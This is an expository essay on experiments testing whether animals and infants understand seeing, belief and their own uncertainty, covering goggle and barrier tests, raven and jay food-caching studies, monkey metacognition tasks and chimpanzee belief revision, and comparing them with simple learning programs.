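This hypothesis is much more definite, but Lurz's recipe also works on it. Removing the dominant's registration of the fruit leaves a rule that dominants go to the place where they were last near the fruit and facing it. Heyes's proposals could still produce much better evidence than the existing experiments have, especially against rivals that appeal to fear, memory or a particular visible cue, but they do not remove the in-principle objection. However, if an animal passed a transfer test on its first trials, in a situation unlike any it had met before, a sceptic would find it hard to explain where its rule had come from.

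## Blindfolds, goggles and peepholes

Two leading sceptics proposed experiments that would put an animal in such a situation. In 1998 Heyes, drawing on a 1975 dissertation by M. S. Novey, suggested letting chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles that looked the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. The wearer could see through one pair but not the other. The chimpanzees would then meet two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and choose one to beg from. If they used their own experience to work out who could see them, they should beg from the person in the see-through pair.

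Povinelli and Vonk adapted the idea in 2003 as a way round the logical problem. Their version uses buckets.

1. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head, and everything goes dark.
2. She puts a blue bucket over her head, and can still see.
3. She then meets people with these buckets over their heads for the first time, and can beg from any of them.

If the chimpanzee begged from someone in a blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be "highly confident" that she thought of that person as seeing her. They set two conditions. The cue must be arbitrary, as a bucket's colour is to anyone who has never worn it. The chimpanzee must also never have watched others wearing the buckets, because she could then have learned directly that people in blue respond to begging and people in red don't.

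An earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues didn't meet the second condition. Chimpanzees that had played with ordinary buckets could beg from someone with a bucket over her head or from someone holding one on her shoulder. They showed no preference, but a preference would have proved little, because they had often seen how people behave when something covers their faces.

### Infants in blindfolds

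The first successes came from human infants, who tend to look where an adult turns to look. At 12 months they do this even when the adult is blindfolded, but by 18 months they have stopped following blindfolded adults. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tried to change the behaviour of both age groups by giving them experience of blindfolds.

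As a game, an experimenter repeatedly held a black cloth between some of the infants and a toy. For one group, the cloth blocked the view. A second group could see through it, because it had a window or, at 18 months, was a trick cloth that looked opaque but let them see through it from close up. A third group at each age only played with the cloth on a table. In the test, the experimenter always wore an ordinary opaque blindfold and turned her head towards one of two objects. Infants scored 1 for looking first at that object, −1 for looking first at the other and 0 for looking at neither, so their totals over four trials could range from −4 to 4.

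| Age | Experience with the cloth | Infants | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | It blocked their view | 32 | 0.12 |
| 12 months | It had a window | 32 | 0.69 |
| 12 months | It lay on the table | 32 | 0.56 |
| 18 months | It blocked their view | 24 | 0.12 |
| 18 months | They could see through it | 24 | 1.04 |
| 18 months | It lay on the table | 24 | 0.33 |

The largest difference is only about one look in four trials. But Meltzoff and Brooks assigned the infants to groups at random, and the adult behaved the same way towards all of them. The older infants' results are more informative, since everything they had learned about blindfolds before the study would have led them to expect that the adult couldn't see.

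### Masks and boxes for chimpanzees

Results with chimpanzees are more mixed. Vonk and Povinelli reported that chimpanzees did not beg more from people whose buckets had see-through visors. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, then gave 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a test modelled on the one for infants. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes with a face mask it could see through and, on another day, eight minutes with an opaque one. Afterwards an experimenter held up what looked like the same mask and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy on about 60 percent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too quickly and automatically for their looking to reveal what they think the other person can see.

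In their second experiment, 18 chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food. She sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a mesh lid. Before each trial, she opened the lids and showed the chimpanzee peanuts behind them, so it could discover which lid it could see through. When she closed them, both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but she could still see through the mesh from her side.

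The chimpanzees reached into the opaque box on about 56 percent of trials, or 13 to 14 times out of 24, compared with 12 expected by chance. Only ten of the 18 chose it more than half the time. The group's preference was statistically significant, but it supports only tentative conclusions. Choosing the opaque box also brought food, so the chimpanzees could have learned to prefer it during the test. Karg and colleagues found no improvement between sessions, but a gradual improvement would be difficult to detect with an effect this small.

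They also checked that the chimpanzees had no preference for the opaque box when the experimenter had left the room. But the other box in this control had a transparent lid instead of a mesh one, so the control doesn't rule out that the chimpanzees disliked the mesh lid for a reason unrelated to the experimenter.

### Ravens that hear a competitor

Ravens hide food and steal what other ravens have hidden. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested whether ravens protect their food from a competitor they can hear but not see. They used two adjoining rooms with windows between them, and each window had a cover with a small peephole.

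1. Ten ravens hid food while another raven was next door. Sometimes the windows were open, and sometimes covers over both windows and peepholes meant that the birds could only hear each other.
2. The ravens learned to watch through a peephole as a person hid cheese next door, and then to go in and find it. One bird seemed to be afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.
3. The other nine hid food with the windows covered and one peephole open. The next room was empty, but a loudspeaker in it played the sounds of a raven.

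In the first stage, ravens finished hiding their food sooner when another bird could see them, and went back less often to improve the hiding place. They did the same when the peephole was open, although they could see no competitor to give them a cue and had never seen another raven use a peephole.

Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, admire the experiment but object that Bugnyar and colleagues chose these two measures after the fact, and that more obvious ways of protecting food did not differ between conditions. For instance, the ravens hid an average of 2.78 items out of view of the peephole and 1.78 within view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Emery and Clayton also suspect that hearing a bird they could not see may have made the ravens generally wary. Bugnyar and colleagues had already argued against this in their paper, saying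 that wary birds would have avoided their stores altogether, whereas these ravens still went to look at their stores but did not touch them.

A more serious limitation is that a peephole is a very small window rather than an arbitrary cue, and the ravens already knew what other ravens do when they can watch through a window. Bugnyar and colleagues also had no comparison group of ravens that had never looked through a peephole, so it is unclear whether the training mattered. Emery and Clayton made a similar comparison with scrub-jays in 2001. Jays that had hidden food in front of another bird later moved it to a new place only if they had stolen food in the past.

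### False beliefs and anticipatory looking

All these experiments test whether the subject knows what someone can currently see. A false-belief test also measures what the subject expects someone who missed a change to do. Children who hear the story of Maxi and his chocolate answer in words, which apes and infants can't do, so researchers have used anticipatory looking, the tendency to look where one expects something to happen just before it does. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra used it to argue that two-year-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs.

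Apes had repeatedly failed other kinds of false-belief test, as *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* recounts. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried an anticipatory-looking test on chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Bugnyar (2017) describes their videos in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. In one, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. After the man goes away, the attacker moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man then comes back and walks towards the middle. Most of the apes looked first at the haystack where he had last seen his attacker.

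About 40 apes took part, but roughly a quarter looked at neither haystack (or, in a second story, at neither box). The result for the other 29 was statistically reliable when the researchers combined the two stories. The attacker had left, so the apes were not simply looking at where he was. But they could have been following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

The same rule can explain the results of the helping task, which David Buttelmann and colleagues published in 2017. An experimenter put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant later moved it to the other and locked both. The experimenter then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. Apes were more likely to open the other box for him if he had been out of the room during the move than if he had watched it. They may have understood that he had a false belief, or they may have assumed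 that someone who tries to open the box where he left an object wants that object.

In 2011, Senju and colleagues tested this rule by adding blindfolds to the looking test. Thirty-six infants aged 18 months played with either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. They then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in a box, a woman put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When the woman took the blindfold off, 14 of the 18 infants who had played with the opaque blindfold looked first towards the side where the toy had been, compared with six of the 18 who had played with the trick one. Both groups watched the same video, so a rule based only on the woman's visible behaviour could not explain the difference.

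### Apes and the cloth barrier

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, did much the same with 47 apes in 2019. An experimenter wheeled a white cloth barrier in front of each ape and held objects and food beside it and behind it. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. For the other 24 it was a mesh that they could see through from close up, although from further away it looked just like the opaque one. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched this video:

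1. A man watches someone in an ape costume put an object in one of two boxes.
2. The man hides behind what looks like the same cloth barrier.
3. The costumed figure moves the object to the other box, and then takes it away.
4. The man comes out and reaches towards the middle, between the boxes, for six seconds.

Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect him to search the box where he had seen the object. Apes that had seen through it should assume that he knew the object was gone, and so have no reason to prefer either box. Kano and colleagues gave each ape a score

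D = (T − O) / (T + O)

where T is the time it spent looking at the box the man had seen the object go into, and O is the time it spent looking at the other. An ape that looked at the first for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5.

Scores were higher among apes that knew the barrier as opaque, and only those apes looked at the first box more than expected by chance. Heyes had suggested that in the blindfold experiment, infants who knew the trick blindfold may have been less distracted by it and so more likely to notice the puppet taking the toy. Kano and colleagues checked for this in the apes and found no difference in how long the two groups watched the barrier and the boxes during the video.

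The evidence is still thin. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box at the end, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The groups did not differ in where they looked first, which was the measure that Bugnyar describes for the 2016 study. The difference in scores had a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3 percent of the time if the apes' experience made no difference. That sounds stronger than it is. Under fairly general assumptions, the most that a p-value can favour a real effect over chance is

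1 / (−e × p × ln p)

which for p = 0.033 is about 3.3. Someone who thought at the outset that apes were as likely to pass as to fail should therefore end up no more than about 77 percent confident that they passed.

### Attempts to repeat the looking tests

Doubts about anticipatory looking have grown since the first studies. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports a test of 160 two-year-olds with the original videos, by a team that included two of the original researchers. Even in simple trials where the actor had no false belief, only 54 percent of the children correctly anticipated what she would do, so the experiment couldn't show whether they understood false beliefs.

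ManyBabies, a project in which many infant laboratories run the same experiment, tested an easier distinction, between an agent who knows where something is and one who doesn't. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the 703 adults looked ahead differently in the two cases. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated simple actions. Toddlers may still be able to tell knowledge from ignorance, because looking ahead may be a poor way to measure it. But the 2011 blindfold result, with 18 infants in each group, is now much less secure than it once seemed.

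The apes' results have been more consistent. Kano and colleagues report that attempts to repeat the 2007 test had generally failed when the object was moved after the actor had left. They used this harder version, and the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked ahead much as apes had in 2016. The result held without the three apes that had seen the same version in the earlier study. But many of the same researchers ran both studies, so an independent laboratory would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on it much.

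### Dogs that remember the screen

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, report a clear failure. They tested 92 pet dogs in two experiments. In the first, 32 dogs found out that they could see through the screen inside one tunnel but not the screen inside another. The tunnels were different colours, and the dogs could not see the screens from where they started each trial.

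The experimenter first checked that the dogs had learned this. She sat out of sight and made chopping noises, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel through which they could see her. She then knelt in view of the dogs and looked through one of the tunnels at a bucket on their side. The dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In the second experiment, they could steal forbidden food, and did not go first to the piece that the opaque screen hid from her.

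So the dogs remembered how the screens affected their own view but apparently didn't apply this to the experimenter. Dogs do respond to whether people's eyes are open, which way people are facing and whether ordinary barriers block their view. Their failure here suggests that the test requires more than familiarity with how people behave, as Heyes and Povinelli intended. But the dogs may have failed only because the set-up was confusing, since they had to remember which tunnel was which and imagine looking through it from the other end.

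### Lurz's objection

Even a convincing success would not satisfy Lurz, who applies his recipe to the sceptics' own test. While an ape is getting to know the barrier, it may learn only that the barrier blocks the line from its eyes to an object. It already knows how others behave when something blocks their line of gaze. It can put these together and expect the man to search the last place to which he had a clear line, without ever thinking about what he sees or believes. A mindreader would reason

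barrier blocks gaze → he can't see → he believes the object is still there → he searches there

and Lurz's ape would reason

barrier blocks gaze → he searches the last place in his line of gaze

Meltzoff and Brooks similarly say that, on the most modest interpretation, infants learn a property of the blindfold, namely that one can't see through it. But this property concerns how the blindfold affects a viewer, and the infants must learn it from their own experience and apply it to someone else. Lonardo and colleagues likewise point out that a barrier is opaque or transparent only in relation to a visual system.

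This shows that what the infants learn is about vision, but not that they think of it as vision. An infant could notice that toys vanish behind the cloth and expect other people to act as if the toys had vanished. It would then connect its own view directly with another person's behaviour, like the teacher in Roche's example of the two lines. Meltzoff and Brooks themselves see special merit in the idea that infants learn a spatial rule about viewer, barrier and object, which is close to what Lurz has in mind.

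Lurz proposed a different experiment that he thinks would avoid the problem. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It also learns that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. It must then decide whether to go for a yellow banana behind the red barrier. The dominant has a clear line of gaze to the banana, so a subordinate that considers only lines of gaze should expect him to take it, while one that understands that the banana looks orange to him should expect him to leave it.

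Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, argues that the recipe works here too. A behaviour-reader could put yellow things behind red barriers in the same category as orange things in the open, and expect the dominant to ignore both. Buckner thinks no cleverer design will end this dispute, because the same difficulty arises for every concept. People recognise cows by their shape, their mooing and the smell of manure, and a horse with the right costume and sound effects could fool them. We still say people have a concept of cows and not merely of those signs. Sceptics about mindreading must therefore explain why an animal's concept of seeing should meet a stricter standard.

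Mirrors are a more practical way to separate seeing from a direct line of gaze, because people can see things in a mirror that aren't straight in front of them. In an experiment Lurz and colleagues published in 2018, chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors. Kano and colleagues cite it as evidence against the line-of-gaze explanation.

Povinelli has also questioned how much thinking about other minds contributes to human behaviour. In a 2000 essay with Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone, quoted in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, he proposed that people often describe behaviour in mental terms without those descriptions directly prompting what they do. If so, even an adult who passed the goggles test might choose by a rule about blocked gaze and think about seeing only afterwards.

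### Learning without reward for the act

If the positive results are real, the test excludes the simplest learned explanation. The apes and infants had never seen anyone else use the barrier or blindfold, so they couldn't have learned what people do with it. To pass, a behaviour-reader would have to combine a general rule about blocked gaze with its own discovery that this particular object blocks gaze. It would then be treating a cloth's effect on its own view as the same kind of thing as a wall's effect on someone else's. Such a rule is closer to a concept of seeing than a rule about dominants that were present and facing the food, but varied tests of this kind would not rule it out, because the same rule would cover them all.

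The results count more heavily against operant learning as an explanation of the subjects' own behaviour. Kano's apes could sip juice wherever they looked, so reward had not trained them to look at one box rather than the other. What they learned about a barrier by looking at it later affected where they expected a man in a video to search. Like a rat that avoids the lever for pellets that made it ill, they combined what they had learned on separate occasions, which reinforcement of past acts alone can't explain. Even if the apes thought only about lines of gaze, they seem to have had something like a belief about the barrier.

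The dogs' behaviour supports this conclusion even though they didn't pass the test and showed no sign of considering what the experimenter could see. Most of them went to the tunnel that would let them watch her, although they couldn't see the screens from where they started. They may have learned to approach that tunnel because they had enjoyed looking through it, but they had looked from the other side of the room. It is simpler to suppose that they knew where the transparent screen was and used it to watch her.

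## Monkeys, jays and chimpanzees compared with programmed simple learners

Lurz's rule about blocked gaze, like most of the sceptics' rival explanations, is stated in ordinary English. It doesn't specify how long an ape takes to learn the rule, how often the ape makes mistakes or what it does when the rule conflicts with another. Anyone who writes such an explanation as a computer program has to settle these details. The program then produces a definite result for every experiment, including untried ones, so experiments can show that it is wrong. It can also do better than its critics expect, as simulated habits did when they passed for planning.

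### Monkeys that decline hard trials

People who aren't sure of an answer often say so or ask for help. Psychologists call this knowledge of one's own knowledge metacognition. A monkey with this knowledge would represent something about its own mind, so it would presumably have beliefs too.

In experiments that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1997, monkeys judged whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. Right answers earned food, and wrong ones led to a time-out in which the monkey could earn nothing. A third response skipped the trial. The monkeys skipped mostly when the density was close to the boundary between dense and sparse, as if they knew they were unsure. But they could see the dots, and boxes of middling density had brought more time-outs than others, so a monkey could learn to avoid those boxes just as a chimpanzee could learn what to do when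 the trainer wore white.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment, which *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes, tested memory. Macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out from others after a delay. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. Longer delays made them less accurate and led them to decline more tests, but they stayed accurate after long delays on the tests they took when free to decline. They had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they weren't reacting to how hard the choice looked.

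Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, identify two signs that researchers usually take as evidence of metacognition:

- the animal declines more often as the task gets harder
- it is more accurate on trials that it could have declined but didn't than on trials that it had to take

Jozefowiez and colleagues describe a program that shows both signs in most of these tasks. They built it from familiar learning principles, and no part of it represents uncertainty or knowledge of what it knows.

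A simpler learner illustrates how this can happen. Let p be the chance of a right answer, R the large reward for it, C the cost of a mistake and s the small reward for declining. The safe small reward is the better choice when

s > p × R − (1 − p) × C

Suppose that a right answer earns a peanut worth 1, a mistake costs nothing and declining earns a pellet worth 0.6. It then pays to decline whenever p is below 0.6. Suppose also that the animal's memory of the picture is sometimes strong, in which case it chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, and sometimes faint, in which case it manages only 40 percent. The learner keeps running scores, like the model-free rat, but keeps separate ones for strong and faint memories. After enough trials the scores settle at these values:

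| Memory of the picture | Score for taking the test | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Faint | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A learner that always makes the higher-scoring choice takes the test when its memory is strong and declines when its memory is faint. If its memory is nearly always strong after a short delay but strong only half the time after a long one, it will decline hardly any tests after short delays and half of them after long ones. After long delays, it gets 90 percent of the tests it chooses to take right, but only 65 percent when it has to take them all, because half of those tests rely on faint memories, with which it is right 40 percent of the time. It shows both signs of metacognition, although it has only learned which choice scores higher when its memory is strong and which when it is faint.

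Betting tasks give the same result. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* also describes a task by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace in which monkeys tried to pick out a picture they had seen before, then touched one of two icons. The risky icon brought a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, while the safe icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after errors. If the large reward is worth three times the small one, the risky icon brings more on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in three, and a simple learner can learn when to choose it from the rewards for each icon.

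The program needs some signal that distinguishes strong memories from faint ones. In the dot task it could use the density on the screen, but in Hampton's task the same pictures appeared repeatedly, and a picture that was easy to remember on one trial might be hard on the next. The monkeys could have used the length of the delay, which they could presumably sense. Hampton therefore included some trials with the usual delay but no picture at the start, and the monkeys declined these tests more often. This makes it less likely that they relied on the delay, although they may have noticed that the picture was missing.

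Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, made it still harder for monkeys to rely on visible cues. The monkeys saw five pictures in a row and then had to choose which of two had come first. When the two had appeared close together, the monkeys were less accurate and more likely to avoid the test. The difficulty depended on when the monkey had seen the pictures, so a rule about particular pictures would not have helped. A learner could still avoid the harder tests if it had a signal of how clearly it remembered the order.

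The program may have metacognition, because it responds to the strength of its own memory, and one could reasonably say that a monkey that does the same knows when it remembers. One could also say that a faint memory is just another cue, like hunger, and that responding to it doesn't require any idea of memory or of being wrong. Jozefowiez and colleagues call metacognition "a necessarily ill-defined concept" and recommend developing and testing models of what the animals do instead of looking for better criteria.

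Crystal and Foote (2009), in a separate paper also titled *Metacognition in animals*, draw a different conclusion from similar models. They agree that simple mechanisms are enough to explain the results from existing methods, but they think the field needs new methods and perhaps new standards of evidence.

### Rewards that arrive late

Smith and his colleagues had already tried a new method in 2006, withholding feedback on each choice because their critics' programs learn from what follows each choice. A monkey had to finish a block of trials before it received all its rewards together, followed by all its time-outs, so it could not tell which answers had been wrong. One of the two monkeys still skipped the hardest trials, as people did in the same task. In 2010 Justin Couchman and colleagues went further and moved monkeys from one kind of task to another under this sort of feedback. The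 monkeys again declined the most difficult trials.

*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) concludes that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly. Delayed feedback does rule out a program that learns only when the reward immediately follows the choice. But Mike Le Pelley showed in 2012 that a simple reinforcement learner could reproduce the pattern Couchman and colleagues found.

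It may seem surprising that delayed feedback doesn't prevent such learning, but the block total still contains some information about every choice in the block. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a time-out costs 2 and skipping earns nothing, and that each block has four trials. If the other three bring in an average of 1.5, the average totals will be

- 1.5 + (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2) = 2.35 when the monkey answers an easy trial that it gets right 95 percent of the time
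- 1.5 + (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = 1.0 when it guesses on a hard trial
- 1.5 when it skips a trial

A learner that credits every choice in the block with the whole total will therefore come to prefer answering easy trials and skipping hard ones. It will learn slowly, because variation in the results of the other three trials obscures the effect of each choice. If all four results vary about equally, it needs roughly four times as many trials as with immediate feedback. Laboratory monkeys often do thousands of trials, so needing more is not much of an obstacle. They may also have learned something from earlier training with immediate rewards.

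A sharper test would therefore use the first few blocks of a new task, before even an efficient learner could have worked out which trials to skip. Kornell and colleagues came fairly close to this in 2007, when monkeys that had learned to bet on perceptual judgements immediately bet sensibly on a memory task. A learner with scores for particular images could not have done that, but one with scores for a general feeling of difficulty could have, provided perception and memory produce the same feeling.

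The two sides also disagree about whether rewarding an animal for declining a trial is a problem. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith and colleagues worry that rewarding the "uncertain" response makes it attractive for its own sake. Jozefowiez and his co-authors reply in *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009) that such rewards need not spoil an otherwise convincing demonstration, even for sceptics, and that an animal with nothing to gain from its choices won't choose at all. They seem to be right on the second point, because unless skipping a trial is worth more to the monkey than a likely time-out, even a monkey that knew it was unsure would have no reason to skip.

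Monkeys also look for information without having learned to press a special key. The 2024 study *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* let wild macaques look into tubes before choosing one. They performed much like captive macaques, so extensive laboratory training can't explain the behaviour. Some checked less when looking took more effort, and some checked more when the food was better. But only one did both, the group as a whole did neither, and monkeys sometimes looked even when they already remembered where the food was. A monkey that simply searches until it sees food would also look more often when it had not seen where the food went.

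Brain studies provide some evidence that behaviour alone can't. *Knowing Ourselves Together* mentions experiments in which researchers temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys. This changed how well the animals' confidence matched their accuracy, without a corresponding change in accuracy. One process seems to do the task while another assesses it. The paper adds that the second process may be automatic, and that an animal could learn to use it by model-free reinforcement, which would make it rather like the table of four scores.

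### Jays that hide their food again

Western scrub-jays hide food and steal what other jays have hidden. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes two experiments from Emery and Clayton's 2001 study of these birds. In the first, seven jays hid worms in trays, sometimes with another jay in the next cage and sometimes alone. Several hours later they got the trays back in private, and they moved a larger proportion of their worms to new places if they had been watched. In the second, each jay hid worms in one tray in front of another bird and in a second tray alone, and then got both trays back together. It moved a larger proportion of the worms from the tray that the other bird had seen.

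A jay would do this if it remembered that another bird had seen where the worms were and expected that bird to steal them. Van der Vaart and colleagues wrote a program in which a simulated jay does the same without remembering that anyone was there:

1. Being watched is stressful, and stress makes a jay want to hide more food. So a watched bird sometimes digs up a worm it has just hidden and hides it somewhere else.
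2. Each time it hides a worm, it stores a memory of the place. Repeated use strengthens the memory, and time weakens it.
3. A bird that has moved its worms about therefore remembers hiding food in places that are now empty.
4. Hours later, the bird searches where its memories of hiding food are strongest. The more often it moved its worms earlier, the more often it finds nothing.
5. Finding nothing is also stressful. If it has failed often enough in a tray, it hides the next worm it finds there again.

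For the last step, the program compares remembered failures with all remembered attempts in the tray:

risk = A(failures) / [A(failures) + A(successes)]

A is the total strength of the memories of each kind. The bird hides the worm again if the risk is above 0.6. With three failures and one success, all equally well remembered, the risk is 0.75, so the bird hides the worm again. With one failure and one success, equally well remembered, the risk is 0.5, so the bird does not hide it again.

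The simulated jays moved more worms after being watched, and more from the watched tray than from the private one, as the real jays had. Van der Vaart and colleagues also simulated a later experiment with nine jays, in which the onlooker was dominant, subordinate or absent, and one tray was nearer to it than the other. The real jays moved more worms if a dominant bird had watched them. They also seemed to move a larger share of what they had hidden in the nearer tray than in the farther one, although there were too few jays for a statistical test.

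The program reproduced both patterns. Dominant onlookers caused more stress, so the simulated jays moved their worms more often and later became more confused. They also followed one learned rule, to hide food away from other birds, and put only about a quarter of their worms in the nearer tray. Searches of that tray were then more likely to fail, so they moved a larger share of the worms they found.

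Van der Vaart and colleagues present this as an answer to Tomasello and Call's complaint that sceptics need a new rule for every experiment, since one mechanism accounts for three patterns. But they chose several settings to match the real birds, including how often a watched jay moves a worm, how quickly memories fade and how many failures it takes before a bird hides food again. They report that the results depended only mildly on three of these settings. Even so, fitting known results is weaker support for the program than predicting new ones would be.

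They did make four new predictions:

- birds that move more worms during recovery will also have moved more during the first session
- during recovery, birds will start moving worms only after several searches have failed
- birds will always move a larger share of the worms from emptier trays
- any source of stress will make birds move more worms, whether or not another bird was involved

The last prediction most clearly separates the program from an explanation based on thieves and what they have seen. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggested testing it by secretly removing some of a jay's food before returning the tray to the bird.

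### Stolen peanuts

A year later, Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this prediction on eight jays. Each jay could hide up to 20 peanuts in a tray in private, and on average the birds hid about 14. The experimenters then took the tray away and emptied it. About half an hour later, the jay got 40 more peanuts, a new tray and either the robbed tray or one in which it had never been able to hide anything. Both the robbed tray and its alternative were empty, but only the robbed one should have been an unpleasant surprise.

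If losing food is stressful and stress makes jays hide food, the jays should have hidden more peanuts after finding the robbed tray, but they hid about the same number either way. They evidently noticed the theft, since they put a smaller proportion of the new peanuts in the robbed tray than in the other empty tray.

In a second experiment, each jay hid food in a single tray, once with another bird watching and once alone. A pattern of dots on each peanut half showed when the jay had hidden it. Later, in private, the jays took out a higher proportion of the peanuts they had hidden while watched. The simulated jay can't easily do this, because it calculates the risk for the tray as a whole and so has no basis for moving one peanut and leaving another next to it. But the evidence for the difference is modest, since Thom and Clayton's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.031 and a two-sided test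 would have given about 0.06. The difference in how many peanuts the birds hid again was more reliable. When they first hid the food, the jays hid about as many peanuts with another bird watching as they did alone, whereas Thom and Clayton take the program to predict that watched birds hide more. They concede that they counted only how many peanuts each jay hid in these sessions, not how often it moved them, so being watched might still have made the birds move their food more.

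The theft experiment also differs from the one van der Vaart and colleagues had suggested, which was to remove some of the food and see whether the jay moved the rest. Thom and Clayton removed all of it, so they counted newly hidden peanuts instead. They argue that this is fair because, in the program, the same urge drives both hiding food and moving it. With only eight birds, they could also have missed a small effect.

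The two experiments are good evidence against the program as van der Vaart and colleagues wrote it, but much weaker evidence that jays think about what other birds know. A jay could remember hiding certain peanuts with another bird present, and move them later, without considering what that bird saw. Lurz's recipe leads directly to this explanation. Unlike the simulated birds, the jays do seem to remember the social setting in which they hid the food.

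### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The most recent case concerns a chimpanzee's own beliefs about where food is. Chappell's *What Behaviour is About* requires a belief to respond to several kinds of evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) asked whether chimpanzees also give up a choice when they get better evidence for another. The researchers worked at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Each experiment included between 15 and 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

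In the first experiment, one of two boxes held food. The experimenter gave the chimpanzee a clue that pointed to one box and let it choose, then gave it a clue that pointed to the other and let it choose again. The strong clue was seeing the food through a glass pane, and the weak one was hearing it rattle when the experimenter shook the box. In the second experiment, the rattle was the strong clue and a trail of food leading to a box was the weak one. In both experiments, the chimpanzees usually changed their choice if the strong clue came second and kept it if it came first, so they were not just treating every rattle as a poor clue.

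The third experiment had three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue.

In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees could see food in one box and had heard food in a second box. After they chose, they heard another sound from the second box. In half the trials, it was the same food rattling again, so they learned nothing new. In the other half, they had first heard a piece of food drop into the box and now heard another drop. They were more likely to switch to the second box after another drop than after another rattle.

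The fifth experiment undermined the strong clue after a weaker one had pointed to a different box. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In another, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, then discovered either that the pane had a picture of an apple on it or that it was clear. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear pane.

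The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) gives figures for the first two experiments, which each had 15 chimpanzees, and the fifth, which had 22. In all three, differences as large as those observed would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The stone and the picture had much the same effect. Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 percent of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. These results are far more consistent than those of the experiments with masks and barriers.

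### Programs that add up clues

Schleihauf and colleagues also wrote down several ways in which a chimpanzee might choose, and fitted each to the data as a program. The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) describe the programs for the first two experiments:

- rational choice, which adds up all the evidence so far
- cue saliency, which uses only the strongest clue
- belief perseveration, which uses only the first clue
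- recency bias, which uses only the latest clue
- a null program, which ignores the clues

Invented numbers show how their predictions differ. Give a strong clue a strength of 2 and a weak clue a strength of 1, and suppose that a chimpanzee chooses the first of two boxes with probability

P = Φ(evidence for the first box − evidence for the second box)

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. It gives 50 percent when the evidence is equal, 84 percent when the first box is ahead by 1 and 98 percent when it is ahead by 2. The chance that the chimpanzee's second choice is the box with the strong clue is then as follows. Schleihauf and colleagues used the last two programs only for the first two experiments.

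| What the chimpanzee learns | Adds up evidence | Strongest clue only | First clue only | Latest clue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clue, then weak clue | 84% | 98% | 98% | 16% |
| Weak clue, then strong clue | 84% | 98% | 16% | 98% |
| Other box rattles again | 84% | 98% | | |
| More food drops into other box | 50% | 98% | | |
| Leaf comes out of rattling box | 84% | 98% | | |
| Stone comes out of rattling box | 16% | 98% | | |

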